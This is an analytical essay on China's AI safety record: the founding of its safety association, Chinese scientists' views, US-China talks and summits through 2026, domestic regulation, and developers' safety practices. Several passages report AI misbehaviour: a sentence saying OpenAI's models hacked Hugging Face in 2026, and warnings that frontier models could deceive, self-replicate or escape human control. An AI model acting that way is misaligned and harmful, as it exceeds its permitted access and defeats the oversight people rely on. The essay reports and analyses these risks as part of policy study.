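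CnAISDA launched publicly in February 2025. A summary of MIRI's memo puts its founding in June 2025, which is too late, because Tsinghua University's *China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) describes its event at the Paris AI summit on 11 February. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) found that a website with the same Chinese name already existed by September 2024, the month Zeng showed that name on a slide at the United Nations.

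### Scientists outside the circle

A poll of Chinese AI researchers would be the best test of whether the signatories are typical, but nobody seems to have published one. The nearest substitute is Corvino and Li's *Survey* (2024), the poll of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Eighty per cent of them agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. About 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI, yet the students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Students are not researchers, and their views may have changed in the more than two years since the poll. Still, if Yao's students shared his fears, AI would probably have ranked higher.

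*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), which examines writing by Chinese scholars and policymakers, likewise attributes worries about existential risk to an "influential minority".

Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo did not sign in 2023, and their involvement in the dialogues has since differed. Huang signed the Beijing statement. He had also signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he later argued for building stronger shields rather than blunting the spear. Zhou attended the Shanghai dialogue. He is not among the signatories, but two researchers from his laboratory are.

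Zhang Bo is on none of the four lists, and he is the closest of the three to a sceptic. In 2022 he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to make weapons and worried more about deepfake fraud. The Beijing signatories later thought the weapons danger serious enough for a red line. He also holds that truly intelligent machines cannot be completely obedient and need some freedom, which is in tension with the signatories' insistence on human control.

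China may have more AI pessimists than are publicly visible. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that censors removed posts about self-driving car crashes and suggests that officials, who see AI as an economic engine, may be silencing pessimists. Yet professors can still discuss human extinction, perhaps because warnings about future machines do not threaten this year's sales. If so, official tolerance of the dialogues is weaker evidence of sympathy than it seems.

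### Influence or permission

After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". A news report reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described the officials' presence as tacit endorsement. The scientists met officials again in Shanghai. CnAISDA launched eleven months after the first of these meetings, and party leaders began to speak more openly about grave risks from AI.

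That sequence fits equally well with two theories, that the dialogues changed official thinking or that official thinking was already changing and made the dialogues acceptable. The norms that Xue's committee wrote came out two years before Ditchley, and the Chinese government published its own initiative on governing AI shortly before the scientists published their statement. Beijing also had a motive for creating CnAISDA that was unrelated to fear of AI. In November 2024 ten governments and blocs launched a network of safety institutes without China, which had no institute to represent it. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the scientists, think the party supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions.

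The case of Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, counts against giving the dialogues too much credit. He was the expert who briefed the Politburo, the party's top leadership, at its study session on AI in April 2025, and he is on none of the four lists. Three months later he warned in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could escape human prediction and control, which Concordia AI says was his first public comment on the subject. The idea may have come from Yao's circle, from Western writers or from his own work, but he did not need to attend a dialogue to acquire it.

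## What the Chinese government and Chinese AI companies have done since

Conduct is better evidence of cooperation than signatures, because a regulator that delays a product, or a company that makes its own model worse at something, gives something up. Diplomatic agreements fall somewhere in between, since they can commit governments to a great deal or to almost nothing.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

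On 1 November 2023, the day after CHAI published the Ditchley statement, China joined the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries in the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to keep working together. The declaration contained hardly any specific commitments, so it is a weak test of Truss's prediction that China would not abide by anything agreed at the summit.

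A smaller group of ten governments and the European Union went further the next day and agreed to work with ten companies to test new models for dangerous capabilities, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Neither China nor any Chinese company is listed. The document gives no reason, but British ministers had said before the summit that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. The hosts probably left China out, so its absence should not count as a refusal.

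The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) says this was because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Beijing complained about American restrictions in its own account of the meeting, which fits Singer's explanation. The Geneva talks therefore support McGuire's view that Beijing uses safety talks to try to get chips.

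Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower point in Lima in November 2024, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. But two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a longer blueprint on military AI that about sixty countries supported at a summit in Seoul.

### Three summits in 2026

President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The Wire China cites American reports that the agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source AI tools by non-state groups. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed "standard guardrails". Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* pointed out that no such standard exists. China announced a dialogue on AI without giving a date, but the United States had issued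 no matching statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* appeared the following week.

The dialogue began in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) places it within consultations on trade, so economic officials led it rather than technical experts. The most concrete proposal, reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who asked that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

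After the visit, both governments published statements committing them, in almost the same words, to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements side by side. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name.

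Matching texts from the US and Chinese governments are the best diplomatic evidence so far that Beijing will agree to something. But neither government defined "incident". In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and nobody outside the talks can say whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about it.

Bessent raised expectations on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Americans described two points of agreement:

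- Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his remarks.

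The official Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, does not mention guardrails or military decisions.

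That silence matters because Beijing did publish the nuclear pledge in 2024. Most likely, the two men said agreeable things to each other in Shenzhen and their officials wrote nothing down. Bessent's sentence also contains two different rules, since requiring a human in every military decision is much stricter than requiring one only in major decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

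There seems to be no official record that the dialogue held its November session. The session was still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, and the Chinese accounts of the summit do not mention it. Perhaps the governments count the leaders' conversation as the session, although it lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran. There is also no public sign that the incident channel works. Two days before the summit, neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

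### What each side wants

In public, Trump has been more reluctant than Xi to endorse controls on AI. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI that is "always under human control". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told an Asia-Pacific gathering that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, as News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports, though he also said that the technology's harmful aspects needed careful management.

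Bessent's position is more consistent. He wants the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and he also thinks an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

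Chips are also the obvious motive for China to seek coordination, though two facts fit that explanation poorly. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September, and Singer warns Washington against any "chips for safety" deal. But Xi repeated his call for coordination even after the new restrictions. CSIS also reports that China had received no Nvidia H200 chips by May, although Washington had licensed some sales, because the Communist Party restricted purchases. Beijing may, however, be holding out for better chips.

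Prestige probably matters as much. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It promises developing countries a share in AI, and Pakistan, a founding member, has warned against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". Xi gains standing with such countries by sounding responsible while Trump rejects rules, and he can call for control without having to accept any as long as Trump keeps refusing.

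### The Ditchley demands in law

Domestic rules are a better test because China can adopt them without waiting for the United States. The table compares the two countries in late 2026 on five things the Ditchley signatories asked for.

| Demand | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of powerful models | compulsory for services offered to the public, whatever their capability | no federal register; developers may give the government early access |
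| Incident reporting | compulsory for serious cybersecurity incidents | compulsory under some state laws |
| Independent audits | optional; regulators also test models themselves | compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
| Red lines and shutdown | compulsory removal of illegal content; only advice on loss of control | no federal rule |
| One third of AI research spending on safety | no rule | no rule |

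China comes closest to the statement's recommendations on registration. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a safety assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 services had done so. The rule took effect two months before the Ditchley meeting, so the meeting did not cause it. It also depends on a service's public reach rather than the model's capability, so a company could train the most dangerous model in the country and use it only internally without filing anything.

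The assessment is demanding. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. The 31 risks on the standard's list mostly concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and individual rights. The standard also advises developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it includes no test for these abilities. The Chinese government already has much of the regulatory system that the Ditchley signatories wanted, but uses it mainly to control speech.

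Developers may do the assessment themselves or hire someone else, so this is not the independent audit described in the Ditchley statement. Incident reporting also only partly matches the statement. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. This requirement would cover a cyberattack by an AI system, but not a model that deceived its testers without doing any damage.

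Chinese practice is furthest from the statement on shutdown. In September 2025 Chinese standards bodies published a framework that treats loss of control as a serious risk, but it is only guidance. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so nobody could shut down every copy. The Chinese government would have to give up much of its open-model strategy to meet the statement's demand that all copies of a dangerous system can be shut down.

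The United States does no better overall. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and does not directly mention testing. Several leading American developers have separate, voluntary agreements for government tests.

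Some US states are stricter than the federal government. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws address catastrophic risk more directly than the Chinese filing rules do. Americans who ask China to adopt the Ditchley programme would still be asking for more than the federal government requires of US companies.

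*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. This may not lead to a general AI law, since one was on the government's legislative plans in 2023 and 2024 and then disappeared from them.

### What Chinese developers do

The best Chinese work on extreme risks comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. In 2025 it tested a range of Chinese and Western models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception, and self-replication. It used yellow lines for early warning and red lines for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines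 for biological and chemical risks. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the laboratory's results similar to his company's. Singer takes this as a sign that the Americans are no longer alone in taking the most extreme risks seriously, so he thinks 2026 is a much better time for talks than 2024 was.

Companies are less consistent. According to a September 2026 column, five out of ten leading Chinese developers publish safety evaluations. Such counts depend heavily on what qualifies as an evaluation, because one company may publish a page on how often its model refuses rude requests and another a study of weapons risks. The Ditchley signatories wanted proof of safety before release, but DeepSeek published a detailed safety evaluation of its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model.

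In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba a D minus. The institute, headed by Ditchley signatory Max Tegmark, grades by the standards of people who worry about extreme risks. The best American companies got a C plus, but Meta and xAI also got a D. On that evidence, the gap between careful and careless American developers is about as wide as the gap between the two countries.

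Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Companies compete on such scores, so giving up nearly ten points is better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement. Filtering the training data also suits an open-weight model, because users can often remove its tendency to refuse requests but have to teach it anything it never learned.

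But 81 per cent is far above the previous model's 33 per cent. Moonshot slowed the growth of a dangerous skill and then, twelve days after the release, published the weights. The London signatories had asked for delays in such cases. The Beijing signatories' red line on cyberattacks would have required Moonshot to show that the remaining skill was safe.

### The *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in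 an outlet this authoritative.

The *Qiushi* essay is better evidence than the Ditchley statement. *Qiushi* is written for party members rather than foreign hosts, so courtesy does not explain the warning. Its editors also choose deliberately when they print alarming claims about an industry the party favours, so the essay is a sign that the party itself now accepts such language, rather than just letting a few professors use it.

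The essay is still not policy, and it is about global governance, where Beijing wants to lead. Officials could cite the danger of extinction to promote the World AI Cooperation Organization as easily as to restrain Chinese companies. A binding rule on loss of control in the promised legislation would show that they meant to restrain companies.

### Negotiation and compliance

China has joined the Bletchley Declaration, published the nuclear pledge and matched the American text of September 2026, so it is false that Beijing will not make any agreement on AI safety. The record does not contradict McGuire's narrower claim that Beijing will not accept limits on its AI development, because none of these agreements limits what either country may build. But Washington did not offer such limits in 2026 either, so Beijing had no offer to accept or refuse.

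A government that would eventually accept serious limits would very probably have agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel first. A government that would never accept such limits might still have agreed to both about half the time, for prestige or in the hope of getting chips. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would raise a probability of 20 per cent to 33 per cent. The Ditchley statement justified a smaller increase, but a serious agreement would still be unlikely.

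There is very little evidence about compliance. The Bletchley promises were too vague to break, and no outsider can check who controls Chinese nuclear weapons. If the November dialogue did not take place, both governments missed the date. The clearest case involves the company Zhipu, which joined fifteen other developers in May 2024 in promising the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Zhipu missed the deadline, as did the French company Mistral.

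The incident channel could provide a first test of whether the Chinese government itself keeps an inconvenient promise. Reporting a dangerous failure in a Chinese model would embarrass the government and might help its rival, so an early and accurate alert would be evidence that it does. Silence would be harder to interpret, because nobody outside the two governments would know whether there had been anything to report.
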